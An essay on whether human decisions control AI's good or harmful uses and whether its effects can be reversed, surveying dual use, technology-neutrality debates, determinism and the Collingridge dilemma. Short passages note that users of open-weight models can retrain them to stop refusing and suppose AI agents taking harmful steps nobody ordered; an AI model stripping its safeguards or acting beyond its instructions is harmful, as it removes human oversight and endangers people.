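# Human control over the uses of AI, and whether its effects can be undone

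## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, reading a medical scan or writing a program. The same system can often help a fraudster as readily as a doctor. Two beliefs regularly come up when people discuss how to respond to this. The control claim is that human decisions determine whether a technology does good or harm. The reversal claim is that people can undo a technology's bad effects once they recognise them.

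Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, made the control claim in its ordinary form in a 2026 column for Arab News. He was responding to warnings from AI researchers, including Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who had given a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Mekelberg wrote that "technology itself is socially, morally and ethically neutral", and that the people who invent it, introduce it and above all regulate it will determine its direction. He was joining the control claim to the neutrality thesis, the view that a technology's uses can be good or bad but the technology itself is neither. A person can accept the control claim without the neutrality thesis, as the economist Daron Acemoglu did in *Pope Leo could’ve gone further in his encyclical on AI*. He agreed with Pope Leo XIV that technology is "never neutral" but still described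 its outcomes as matters of choice.

Technology policy has a detailed version of the reversal claim. In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, Adam Thierer contrasts two policies. Under the precautionary principle, developers must first prove that an innovation will cause no harm. Under permissionless innovation, anyone may experiment by default and society deals with problems later, unless somebody can make a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, recommended permissionless innovation for AI, with intervention only after the event or through restitution. Restitution is usually money, which can make up for lost wages more easily than for a death. *De machine voorbij* ("Beyond the Machine"), an opinion piece on the Dutch site Joop, gave the everyday version of the claim, that a human being can always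 unplug AI.

Mekelberg makes a weaker claim. He rejects accelerating AI without brakes and dealing with the consequences along the way, and he asks for a pace that gives society time to decide. One of the two claims can be true without the other, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

For policy, the important readings of the two claims are that people have the means to prevent a harm they foresee, and to put right one they notice too late to prevent. Each claim also has a weaker reading that is of little interest. People built and switched on every AI system, so human decisions lie somewhere behind everything it does, and people can always repair some of the damage.

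### Dual use

A technology or piece of knowledge has dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Ammonium nitrate, for example, is both a fertiliser and an ingredient in improvised bombs. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an AI system to help increase the range and payload of a home-built drone so that it can carry medical supplies to remote villages after natural disasters. The same engineering would make the drone more useful to an attacker.

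The term "dual use" had a narrower meaning in arms control and export control, where it referred to things with both civilian and military uses. Its origin is uncertain. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model* traces it to nuclear materials after the Second World War, while *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) credits the US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, with coining it in the 1990s. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) found no use earlier than 1993, but notes that the 1993 text didn't define the term and that its writers evidently took the idea to be familiar. By then, Western governments had coordinated limits on exports of dual-use goods to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years.

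In export law, "dual use" still refers to civil and military uses. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021), the European Union first legislated on dual-use exports in 1994 and adopted new versions of the law in 2009 and 2021. The current EU definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, covers items with both civil and military purposes, including software and technology. The American definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, includes terrorist as well as military applications. *Definition of dual-use items*, a page on Luxembourg's government portal, Guichet.lu, gives examples that include a computer of a certain capacity and a naturally occurring strain of virus.

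Concern about biology widened the term "dual use". The technique that turns a moth-killing bacterium into a fine spray also works for anthrax, and the person who misuses it need not belong to an army. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, quote a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences that contrasted human betterment with bioterrorism, whereas older definitions had contrasted civilian with military uses. They also describe a University of Maryland proposal that covered accidents as well as deliberate misuse. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, the 2004 report marked a shift in concern from technologies and materials, which export controls can stop, to research itself. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* traces a similar shift in writing on AI, towards "beneficial" and "harmful" purposes. *Concept of Dual Use* includes an intermediate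 definition, which counts harmful purposes only where they involve weapons of mass destruction.

The narrow and wide meanings classify cases differently. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens give the example of a scanner that checks soldiers for brain damage after a blast, a military use that is plainly beneficial. A swindler who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice does harm without any military purpose. The control claim is about good and harm, so the wide meaning is the one that fits.

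The weakness of this definition of dual use is that almost everything qualifies. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, observes that people have always known scissors could stab. He would count an item as dual use only if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. What counts would then depend on time and place, so scissors are dual use at an airport security gate but not in a kitchen. Forge's restriction to weapons is too narrow for AI because it leaves out fraud and surveillance, but his point about context still applies.

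Harmful use can also develop gradually. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes how a system for mapping floods may later support border surveillance, and how a category created by rescuers may become an indicator of a security threat. In such cases, it is hard to identify the decision that determined the outcome or the person who made it.

### Who may have control

"Humans decide" leaves open which humans. The saying that a tool is as good as its user places the decision with the user. Mekelberg places it with inventors, introducers and regulators. Harris and colleagues list the individual, local, national and international levels as places where governance of dual-use technology can happen. For AI it helps to separate four:

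- the user, who decides what to ask of a system and what to do with the answer
- the developer, who decides what to build, whom to give it to and what it will refuse
- the government, which can license, restrict, buy or forbid
- all actors together, whose separate decisions produce the overall result.

The relief drone shows that someone can have control at one level and almost none at another. The drone's builder chooses whether it carries medicine or explosives, and the developer of the AI system chooses how the system responds to the request for help. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* sets out two options. The system can give all the help requested, or it can steer the design towards reliability and weather resistance and away from maximum range and payload, which leaves an honest user with a less capable aircraft. Under either option, the developer has almost no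 control over whether anyone builds a long-range drone, because the engineering is in university textbooks.

Control by all actors together poses a separate difficulty, because each may fully control its own conduct and the joint result may still be one that none of them wanted. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a strong argument that AI is poorly suited to joint restraint. States can base a nuclear agreement on a physical difference, since civilian power uses low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The paper argues that civilian and military AI are identical technologies in different settings, so restricting one while permitting the other is "structurally impossible". That is probably too absolute, because export officials already draw lines by a computer's capacity, which they can apply without knowing its owner's intentions. But such lines also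 restrict civilian buyers, so states that rely on them lose some of the good uses.

### What may be reversed

People who say that society can correct its mistakes may mean that it can take a product off the market, get rid of the knowledge behind it, or repair its effects. Governments can restrict the supply of ammonium nitrate, for example, as Australia and Saudi Arabia do because of its use in bombs. But they can't recall the knowledge of how to make it, which Forge notes is at the level of first-year chemistry. If someone does use it in a bomb, builders can repair the damage to buildings, but the deaths are permanent.

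Forge draws a general contrast from cases like this. If the authorities fail once to control the supply of an artefact, they can try again, but once people know how to make a weapon, that knowledge seems to last for all time. He is right to say "seems", because skills can die out when nobody practises them. We can only learn from history whether that ever happens to dangerous knowledge.

How hard an effect is to reverse matters as much as what is being reversed. Reversal is easy when a company can withdraw a faulty update overnight and its customers hardly notice. It is hard when people must give up something substantial to achieve it. Mekelberg expects AI to eliminate many thousands of entry-level jobs, and Ferretti, in *The Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends unemployment benefits, retraining and public investment to soften such losses. A society can afford these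 measures, but they do not give workers back the years they spent out of work. Reversal is impossible when no amount of money or effort would be enough, as with a death. Reversal may also become harder the longer people wait, as firms and habits form around a technology. The extreme is lock-in, where leaving an earlier choice is so hard that almost nobody does it.

Shutting down an AI system therefore acts only on the product. It stops the system from doing more, but does not recall a message the system has already sent or make people forget a method they learned from it.

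### Models, weights, safeguards and agents

How far even the product can be reversed depends on some technical facts about AI. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In training, a computer runs the model on very many examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce the error. A large model has many billions of weights, which together hold what it has learned.

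Weights are data stored in a file that a computer can copy. Many developers keep the file on their own servers and let users reach the model over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, change the model or shut off access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy the model, run it and train it further. The developer can take down its download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

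A safeguard is a measure by the developer that makes a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. Developers train models to decline certain requests, screen inputs and outputs with a second program, or limit who has access. These measures let the developer control the user, but only based on what the developer can see. A person who wants a drone for an attack can claim to be delivering medicine. If the weights are open, a user can leave out the screening program and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

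An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The model receives a goal, selects an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and selects the next action, repeating this until the task ends or somebody stops it. Unlike someone using a hammer, who makes every stroke, the person who chooses an agent's purpose may never see most of its steps. Mekelberg himself warns that AI could bypass human judgement altogether. His version of the control claim rests on a human decision, which would be missing at the moment of harm if that happened. Defenders of the claim would then have to point to an earlier decision, such as the decision to build the agent or to let it run unattended.

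### What each kind of evidence can show

A philosophical argument can show whether a claim is consistent and what else a person who accepts it must accept. One sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all technologies. But no philosophical argument can establish how common the counterexamples are, which matters to anyone who believes that people can mostly control AI or can reverse enough of its effects.

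Formal models derive conclusions from stated assumptions. Suppose that each of two firms gains by releasing a product early, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both waited. Both will then release early, which shows that two firms can each control their own decision without controlling the outcome. Finding out whether real firms face those incentives requires observation. Similarly, models of reversal can show when waiting is better, given some probability of permanent loss, but somebody has to supply that probability.

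A historical case proves that something can happen, such as states giving up a weapon or a company withdrawing a product and repairing the damage. Cases are poor evidence of how often it happens, because historians write more about striking episodes than dull ones. Applying a case to AI also requires an argument that the two technologies are alike in the respect that mattered. An AI model stored as a file that anyone can copy differs from a nuclear reactor in several respects.

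Trials are better at isolating causes. When researchers give a model the same harmful requests with and without a safeguard, and change nothing else, they can attribute a consistent difference in the answers to the safeguard. The finding applies to the requests they tried, and a determined attacker may think of others. Most trials are also short, which makes them weak evidence about harms that take years to appear.

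Records of deployed systems, such as usage logs, incident reports and withdrawal notices, cover what happens outside the laboratory. They can show what people ask for, what agents do without being told to, and what users lose when a company retires a model. They cannot by themselves show what would have happened under a different policy. Companies also hold most of the logs and choose what to publish, and when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, its developer may have no record of it.

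## Philosophical arguments about whether technology is neutral

Mekelberg's remark that technology is neutral repeats a common view. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes Noam Chomsky comparing technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry pointing out that GPS began as a means of launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Most philosophers of technology reject the neutrality thesis. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), suggests that the thesis survives among the public and technology developers partly because nobody had satisfactorily answered the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who defends it at length.

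### Pitt's case for neutrality

Pitt's central idea in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014) is that values belong to people. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates someone to act, and a knife doesn't endorse anything. In Miller's illustration, one person uses a knife to peel an apple for a starving person, and another uses it to murder an innocent person. The knife is the same in both cases, so the moral difference seems to lie entirely with the people.

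Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument in three steps:

1. If artefacts contained values in any non-trivial sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values that way.
3. Therefore artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defends the second step by imagining the blueprint of a road bridge. Someone who claims the bridge contains a value can only point to a number, such as its height above the road. The blueprint also gives the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled reason to call one number a value and the other a measurement. People also disagree about what an artefact stands for. A university's president may see its football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career.

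The trivial sense comes from an argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner about how much evidence is enough. Suppose an engineer can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or by a much cheaper new one. How much proof of safety she demands depends on how she weighs safety against cost, so the finished ceiling reflects her values. Pitt accepts this, but replies that it is true of everything people decide and is not specific to technology. He also defends neutrality for a moral reason, because he thinks people who blame the machine are excusing themselves.

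Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and Heyndels points out that a single possible counterexample would refute this. Heyndels also argues that Pitt's definition confuses a value, such as fairness, with the act of endorsing it. Only people can endorse fairness, but a machine may still make a society more or less fair.

### Winner and the bridges of Long Island

Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* gives the best-known argument against neutrality. Winner argued that choosing a technology can also mean choosing how people live together. In some cases, a designer settles a social question by building the answer into an object. In others, a technology works only, or works best, if people organise themselves in a certain way, whatever their intentions. His example was nuclear power, which he thought was incompatible with a democratic society. That claim is too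 strong, since France and Japan have nuclear plants and free elections. Nuclear power more plausibly favours central control and secrecy without making democracy impossible.

In a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher describes Winner's example of a tomato-harvesting machine that hurt small farmers, though nobody had to use it for a bad purpose. Large farms could afford the machine and harvested far more tomatoes, which lowered the price. Small farmers then had to pick more tomatoes with poorer equipment to earn the same income.

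The example that made Winner's essay famous is less secure. Robert Moses, who directed the building of New York's parks and roads for decades, built low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Drawing on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner claimed that the bridges were built low to stop buses and so keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that Caro's version rested on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a bridge almost half a century later. American parkways already excluded buses and lorries, and Joerges found only one exception at that time, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Visitors could also reach the beaches by other roads. Moses did, however, veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, the most important of his beach parks.

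Later measurements partly support Caro. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives an average clearance of 107.6 inches on the eastbound side, just under nine feet. Campanella also says that the general ban on buses had nothing to do with race. The ban explains why there were no buses on the parkway but not why its bridges were lower than those on other roads with the same ban, and Moses's motive remains unproven.

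The argument against Pitt does not depend on the answer, because a hypothetical bridge of this kind would be enough. The dispute itself also counts against Pitt. Heyndels observes that historians are using ordinary evidence to establish what the bridges were for, which would make no sense if nobody could discover an artefact's purpose.

### Values in materials and in functions

Miller tries to meet Pitt's demand by giving a test for finding values in physical objects. An artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to do so effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. For example, high bars that divide a city bench into single seats keep homeless people from sleeping on it. If the bars have no other reasonable purpose, the bench embodies the value judgement that homeless people should not sleep there. Miller's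 gravest example comes from the philosopher Eric Katz, who studied the furnaces in Nazi death camps. The furnaces had extra chambers for speed and, because their designers expected no mourners, did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart.

Miller answers Pitt's charge of triviality by arguing that artefacts last, even when an engineer changes her mind or a society turns against a prejudice. If Moses did intend to exclude people, his bridges would keep excluding them long after most voters had rejected the idea. A legislature can repeal a ban on buses with one vote, whereas raising the bridges takes money and years of work. Miller adds that old systems are hard to replace because the people who understood them have gone. In 2016 the computers that controlled the American nuclear arsenal still dated from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks.

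Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks several of his arguments fail. For example, Miller says a danger sign embodies the value of safety through its shape and the way it reflects headlights, because an unreadable sign would protect nobody. A defender of neutrality can accept that only some materials will carry the message and still insist that the metal and paint themselves contain no values. As long as both sides describe the sign only by its mass, shape and position, Pitt's defense of neutrality succeeds, because physical descriptions don't include values.

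Heyndels therefore rejects that description as incomplete. Physics alone cannot determine whether something is a good hammer, but anyone who uses hammers can tell. An artefact is a physical object with a function, usually one that somebody intended. He argues that researchers can discover functions from evidence, as historians do when they read a planner's papers, and that some functions are morally good or bad because people can approve or disapprove of the intentions behind them. He concludes that researchers can discover moral values in artefacts. The clearest cases are those in which most later uses match the designer's purpose, such as a Dutch sea dike, which was built to prevent floods and still prevents them.

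A technology can be unfair even if its makers had no bad intentions. Miller and Heyndels both discuss a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels holds that such a camera goes against fairness because it adds to an existing inequality, and that its makers may be to blame for failing to check for the problem.

Heyndels's account fits dual-use technology less well. He allows an artefact's value to change if most people come to use it for something its designer never intended. This gives users a large influence on that value, which is close to what Pitt wanted. But it also relies on what most uses are, which can be misleading when a few uses cause nearly all the harm.

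### From two uses to neutrality

The everyday argument for neutrality is simpler than Pitt's. *On Guns and other Devices* describes the version associated with the American National Rifle Association, according to which guns are equally useful for defending life and for taking it, so only the user and the purpose matter. But a thing can have both a good use and a bad one and still affect how much good or harm results, because the possibility of both uses does not establish how often each will happen or how much each will matter.

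The argument would also make almost everything neutral. Forge's example of scissors shows that almost anything has a harmful use, and Miller notes that people can conceive of some benefit from even the worst practices. Slavery, for example, lowered prices. If having both good and bad uses were enough to make something neutral, even a death camp would be neutral if someone could think of a good use for it. Heyndels considers a more careful version, in which artefacts do embody values but the good and bad ones always cancel out. He doubts that values can be added up this way. Even if they can, there is no reason to expect them to cancel out exactly in every case.

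Danaher sets out the philosopher David Morrow's argument that a new technology changes what people do by making some actions cheaper or easier. For example, a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York may start going to Broadway instead of her local theatre if a fast train cuts the whole outing, including the show, from nine hours to five, even though her tastes have not changed. The same mechanism can do damage. Industrial trawlers make it easy to empty a sea, which is hard to do with fishing rods. Each crew gains by catching more, even though all of them lose if the stock collapses. Morrow argues that the collapse does not come from wicked users, because wanting to earn a living is not wicked.

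Danaher is not fully convinced, because he thinks a fisherman who knows that overfishing will ruin the stock deserves some blame for continuing. Danaher is right about that, but it does not show that technology is neutral. The same people, just as greedy, would have done much less damage with rods, so the equipment accounts for a large part of the difference. Danaher adds that technology can also make good outcomes more likely, as when cheaper monitoring makes fishing quotas easier to enforce.

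Luciano Floridi argues in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2023) that every technology pulls towards both good and evil, usually more strongly towards one of them, because people design it for some uses rather than others. He compares digital technologies to a Swiss Army knife rather than a bayonet. He thinks the pull towards good is "much stronger" in AI, provided that people design it properly, but he gives no measurements in the passages where he says this.

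### The same users with a different result

An invented example shows how much design can matter. Suppose that 1,000 people each use an AI system once, and 10 of them are hostile. Each good use produces 1 unit of benefit, and each harmful use does 200 units of harm. The developer can add a safeguard that, on average, blocks 80 per cent of harmful uses but also, by mistake, 5 per cent of good ones.

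| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Good uses completed | 990 | 940.5 |
| Harmful uses completed | 10 | 2 |
| Total benefit | 990 | 940.5 |
| Total harm | 2,000 | 400 |
| Balance | −1,010 | 540.5 |

The users have the same intentions in both columns, but the system does more good than harm only with the safeguard. Without it, the system does more harm than good even though 99 per cent of uses are good. This is a problem with judging a technology by what most people do with it, as Heyndels does, or with assuming that a tool with many more good uses than bad ones must be beneficial overall.

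The number of hostile users also matters. With 4 among the 1,000, the system without a safeguard would have a balance of 996 − 800 = 196, but with 5 the balance would fall just below zero. With the safeguard, the balance stays positive for up to 23 hostile users. The result therefore depends on both the design and the users' intentions.

The result also depends on assumptions about how users behave. Suppose the 10 hostile users can each try up to three times, stopping once they succeed, and each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of success. About 49 per cent of them will then succeed, causing 976 units of harm. If honest users give up after one refusal, the balance drops to −35.5. A product with a good safeguard may therefore still be harmful if its developer allows unlimited attempts. Trials are needed to measure how much real safeguards block and how much they hinder honest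 users.

### What a defender of neutrality can answer

A defender of neutrality can reasonably reply that the balance changed because the developer, who is also human, decided to add a safeguard. On this view, developers' choices matter too, but humans still decide whether the technology does good or harm, so the example is not evidence of values inside machines.

This reply protects the control claim, but only by moving much of the control from users to developers. Someone who says that AI is only as good as the person using it can no longer mean the person typing the request. The reply also weakens the usual practical conclusion that the law should govern the uses of AI rather than its design. Floridi notes in *On Good and Evil* (OEB Insights, 2023) that people appeal to neutrality when they want this kind of law. If a design choice can turn a loss of 1,010 into a gain of 540.5, lawmakers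 have a reason to look at design as well. They also need to consider its drawbacks, since this safeguard turns away about 50 honest users.

A defender of neutrality can add that the value lies in the situation, not in the artefact. Miller accepts that values depend on context, and says that a gun drifting in outer space embodies none. The unprotected system is beneficial with 4 hostile users and harmful with 10, although its code is identical. The defender's point seems right, and it makes Pitt's question of where the value is located less important than it first appears. People deciding what to build or permit would learn more by asking how a change in design would alter the results among likely users. Pitt can agree that it may alter them a great deal and still hold that values are only in people.

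The two sides also accuse each other of helping people escape blame. Pitt worries about users who say the machine made them do it. Miller replies that arms companies use neutrality to disclaim responsibility for what their customers do. He cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians who thought their work was morally neutral. Both dangers are real, but a designer and a user can each be responsible for the same harm, so blaming one does not excuse the other.

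### Design choices in AI

Pitt's challenge to point to the value looks even harder to meet for an AI model, because nobody can find a preference for safety by looking at a single weight. But Heyndels does not require a value to be visible to the naked eye. In his example, someone who cannot program could not tell from the code whether the social network X artificially boosts its owner's posts, but a skilled programmer might. Researchers can look for a model's values by comparing its answers to many requests and by reading the developer's instructions to the people who trained it.

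Developers make such choices when they collect training data, sometimes without noticing. Miller describes an older case from photography. Laboratories calibrated colour film with a standard card showing a white woman, and photographs of people with darker skin often came out wrong. A developer who collects too few pictures of dark-skinned faces can produce a similar fault in a face-recognition system. The customer who buys the system may have no bad intentions and no way to correct the fault.

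A developer also has to decide what a model does by default when a request leaves room for judgement, as the request about the relief drone did. A model will have a default even if its developer gives the matter no thought, and most users will probably accept it. Never refusing anything is not a neutral starting point either, and in the invented example it is the option that ends in a loss.

By Miller's test, a model's refusals may embody a value even when the abilities they restrict do not. Developers train a model to decline requests for help with a weapon in order to prevent harm, and it is hard to see what else would justify the training. But the ability to write a computer virus has plenty of other justifications, because a model that has it can usually write useful programs too.

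His argument from durability applies unevenly to AI. A developer can change a default on its own servers much more easily than a city can raise a bridge, but a careless choice in an open-weight model may last for years in other people's copies. Careful choices may not last in those copies because users can remove them, whereas people who dislike a low bridge cannot raise it themselves.

### Machines that act for themselves

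In all these arguments a person decides to use the technology, even if someone else has shaped what it does. Danaher thinks neutrality would fail in another way if people no longer made that decision. For most of history, a technology could affect the world only if human beings conceived, made and used it, so there was always someone to praise or blame. A machine that developed and acted on its own preferences would break this link, because it could do harm that no human wanted. Danaher wrote in 2017 that the world was "almost there, but not quite".

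An AI agent can work unsupervised without meeting his condition. If it takes a step that nobody ordered, the cause could be a badly worded instruction or a fault in training rather than preferences in his sense. Such a step might still count against the neutrality thesis, depending on how the thesis is defined. Morrow counts a technology as neutral if its bad effects come only from people with condemnable preferences or from decent users acting in ignorance. A user whose agent does something unexpected did not know what it would do, so the agent remains neutral on this definition, however harmful its action. Danaher objects that the clause about ignorance makes neutrality too easy to establish, and he would count only blameworthy ignorance. On his stricter version, an agent that does harm a careful user could not have foreseen is a counterexample to the thesis, even if the agent has no preferences.

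Heyndels holds that we should assign responsibility to human beings, because the values in an artefact come from human intentions or from culpable failures of attention. If so, a person who hands a task to a machine is responsible for that decision. A company that lets an agent run unattended has chosen to accept the risk of what it may do, and a developer that releases an agent without testing it has chosen not to find out what that risk is. Floridi similarly describes companies' testing of driverless cars and chatbots on the public as a failed attempt to shift responsibility onto users. Heyndels leaves open that people may one day create machines that deserve recognition as members of the moral community, but he doesn't think that calling a technology value-laden transfers blame to it.

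This is a convincing answer about blame, but it gives weaker support to the claim about control, because someone can be responsible for an event they could not control. A dog's owner may be responsible for a bite that he was too far away to stop. Similarly, a court can hold a company liable for an agent's actions even if nobody at the company saw them happen or could have intervened in time. The decision to delegate does give the company control if it can foresee the danger and decline to run the agent. If it could not have foreseen the harm, the fact that a person started the agent shows only that a human decision was part of what led to the harm.

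## Theories of whether competing firms and states can steer a technology

AI developers who would all prefer a slower pace may be like the trawler crews in Morrow's argument, who each control their own conduct but not the joint result. Scholars disagree about how often competition takes away control over the joint result, and about what could restore it.

### Determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul held a bleak version. Allan Dafoe, who studied determinism as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described Ellul's view in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Ellul wrote of *la technique*, roughly the spread of whatever method works best. In his account, people still choose, but they are under so much pressure that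 they all choose the efficient method. A weaver can legally keep her hand loom, for example, but her customers may leave for a cheaper mill.

*Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Heilbroner (1967), divided determinism into two claims. The first is that production technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, with the steam-mill after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity. As evidence, Heilbroner pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that scientists can predict its general direction decades in advance. He attributed the order to limits on what a society knows and can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for instance, understood steam but struggled to make a piston that fitted its cylinder. Heilbroner admitted that he knew of no empirical studies and that his evidence fell well short of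 proof.

If he was right, an inventor who refuses to develop a dangerous idea only delays it until somebody else thinks of it. Dafoe thinks AI has followed this pattern. Researchers understood the basic method of training neural networks long before it had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody was very likely to find out how useful the method was.

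Heilbroner's second claim is that a society's technology shapes how it organises work. Craftsmen could work at home and keep their own hours, whereas a steam-powered factory needed everyone in one building when the machines were running. But he did not think machinery determined a country's politics, since the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as capitalist countries. He also accepted that society influences where technology advances. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts began in France and England but did not become established in either country. It then succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

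Heilbroner differed most from Ellul on whether people's lack of control over technology is permanent. In a market, each firm adopts whatever cuts its costs, so new machines spread without anyone deciding that they should. Heilbroner thought this made technology seem to advance on its own in a period when the means of guiding it were "still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. A determinist of his kind can therefore deny that people can control technology now and still believe that better institutions would let them.

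### Social shaping

Many sociologists and historians came to reject determinism because, when they studied decisions closely, they found people arguing rather than a force called "technology". In 1984 Pinch and Bijker, in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, proposed that researchers study technical objects as social constructs. They called the way different groups can see different things in one object "interpretative flexibility", and the process that ends the argument and makes one design the standard "closure".

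The bicycle is the usual example. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling among the groups to whom the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s meant something. A young athlete could find it thrilling while someone else saw only the danger. The air-filled tyre was also controversial. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, Dunlop thought it was the best cure for vibration, but few people liked it, and sporting cyclists didn't mind the vibration. The sporting cyclists accepted the tyre when it proved faster. After 1898 people took air tyres and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

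This history shows that a design can win for reasons its inventor did not have in mind. It is weaker evidence that people could choose any design they liked. A racer who kept solid tyres would have lost to riders who changed, so competition partly determined which design won, although people first had to care about speed. *The Social Construction of Technology*, by Hans Klein and Daniel Lee Kleinman, makes a broader criticism of this kind, arguing that the approach should take account of structural influences by drawing on political economy and the sociology of organisations.

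Failed technologies offer another argument against determinism. *technological inevitability* (2008), a post on the philosopher Daniel Little's blog, cites the ancient water mill and the Betamax video recorder as technologies that were never fully developed. But Betamax lost to another video recorder, and people went on recording television at home. People may have a good deal of control over which version of a technology succeeds but much less over whether any version does. If so, people could influence what AI systems refuse to do even if nobody could keep such systems from existing.

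### Momentum

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that the balance between choice and constraint changes as a technology grows. He studied whole systems, in which power stations and cables depend on banks, manufacturers and electricity companies. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), also on Little's blog, reports his view that social pressures and technical possibilities together determine how such a system develops. In his essay *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes concluded that anyone who wants to direct technological change has to master politics and economics as well as engineering.

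Hughes used "technological momentum" for the tendency of a large system to keep going in the same direction, because its owners have spent money they cannot recover and its workers have skills that fit nothing else. *Momentum*, a teaching text, presents the idea as a position between fate and free choice. Dafoe's example is the American city built for cars, where homes and shops are now too far apart for most people to walk between them.

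Dafoe nevertheless suspects that many claims about momentum are exaggerated, such as the claim that early investment could have given the world electric cars or cheap solar power decades sooner. He thinks costs and benefits would often have led to the same technology whatever the early choices. If so, a government that misses its chance to act early loses less than Hughes's theory suggests, because it never had as much influence as it seemed.

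### Competition between groups

Dafoe's own theory explains why people might lose control of technology even though they make every decision. Critics of determinism have long replied that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, others can ignore it for a while, but eventually they must adopt it too or lose resources, and perhaps territory, to that group. The technologies that survive are the ones that help groups compete, whether or not anyone likes living with them.

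Dafoe's clearest case is Japan, which gave up firearms for about two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853. He also uses Hughes's work on British electricity. Britain had many small local power systems, which suited its preference for local government, until their cost became excessive and it built a national grid. He dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had already legislated for the grid in 1926, so the case is a better example of economic pressure than of military pressure.

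Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a country like Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, does not base its housing policy on fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but replied that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still move governments, and that people respond to threats long before anyone attacks. This last point makes the theory hard to test, as Dafoe acknowledges. If a government builds a weapon because it fears a rival, a determinist can attribute the decision to competition and a critic can attribute it to the government's ideology.

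Evidence from many countries could help, because it does not depend on inferring one government's motives. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition among states speeds up the adoption of technology, because leaders want to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. But states can adopt a technology faster and still have considerable choice about how to use it.

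Dafoe also observes that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon before anyone can explain why. Both groups can be right, because an engineer may choose a particular machine's design and competition may still determine which machines are common a century later. The theory does not predict how long a group can hold out before the pressure reaches it. Japan, protected by the sea, held out for 200 years, which is long enough to make most policies worthwhile.

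### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described another difficulty, one of timing, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission worried about the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. It could not have foreseen the effects cars would have once towns and jobs depended on them.

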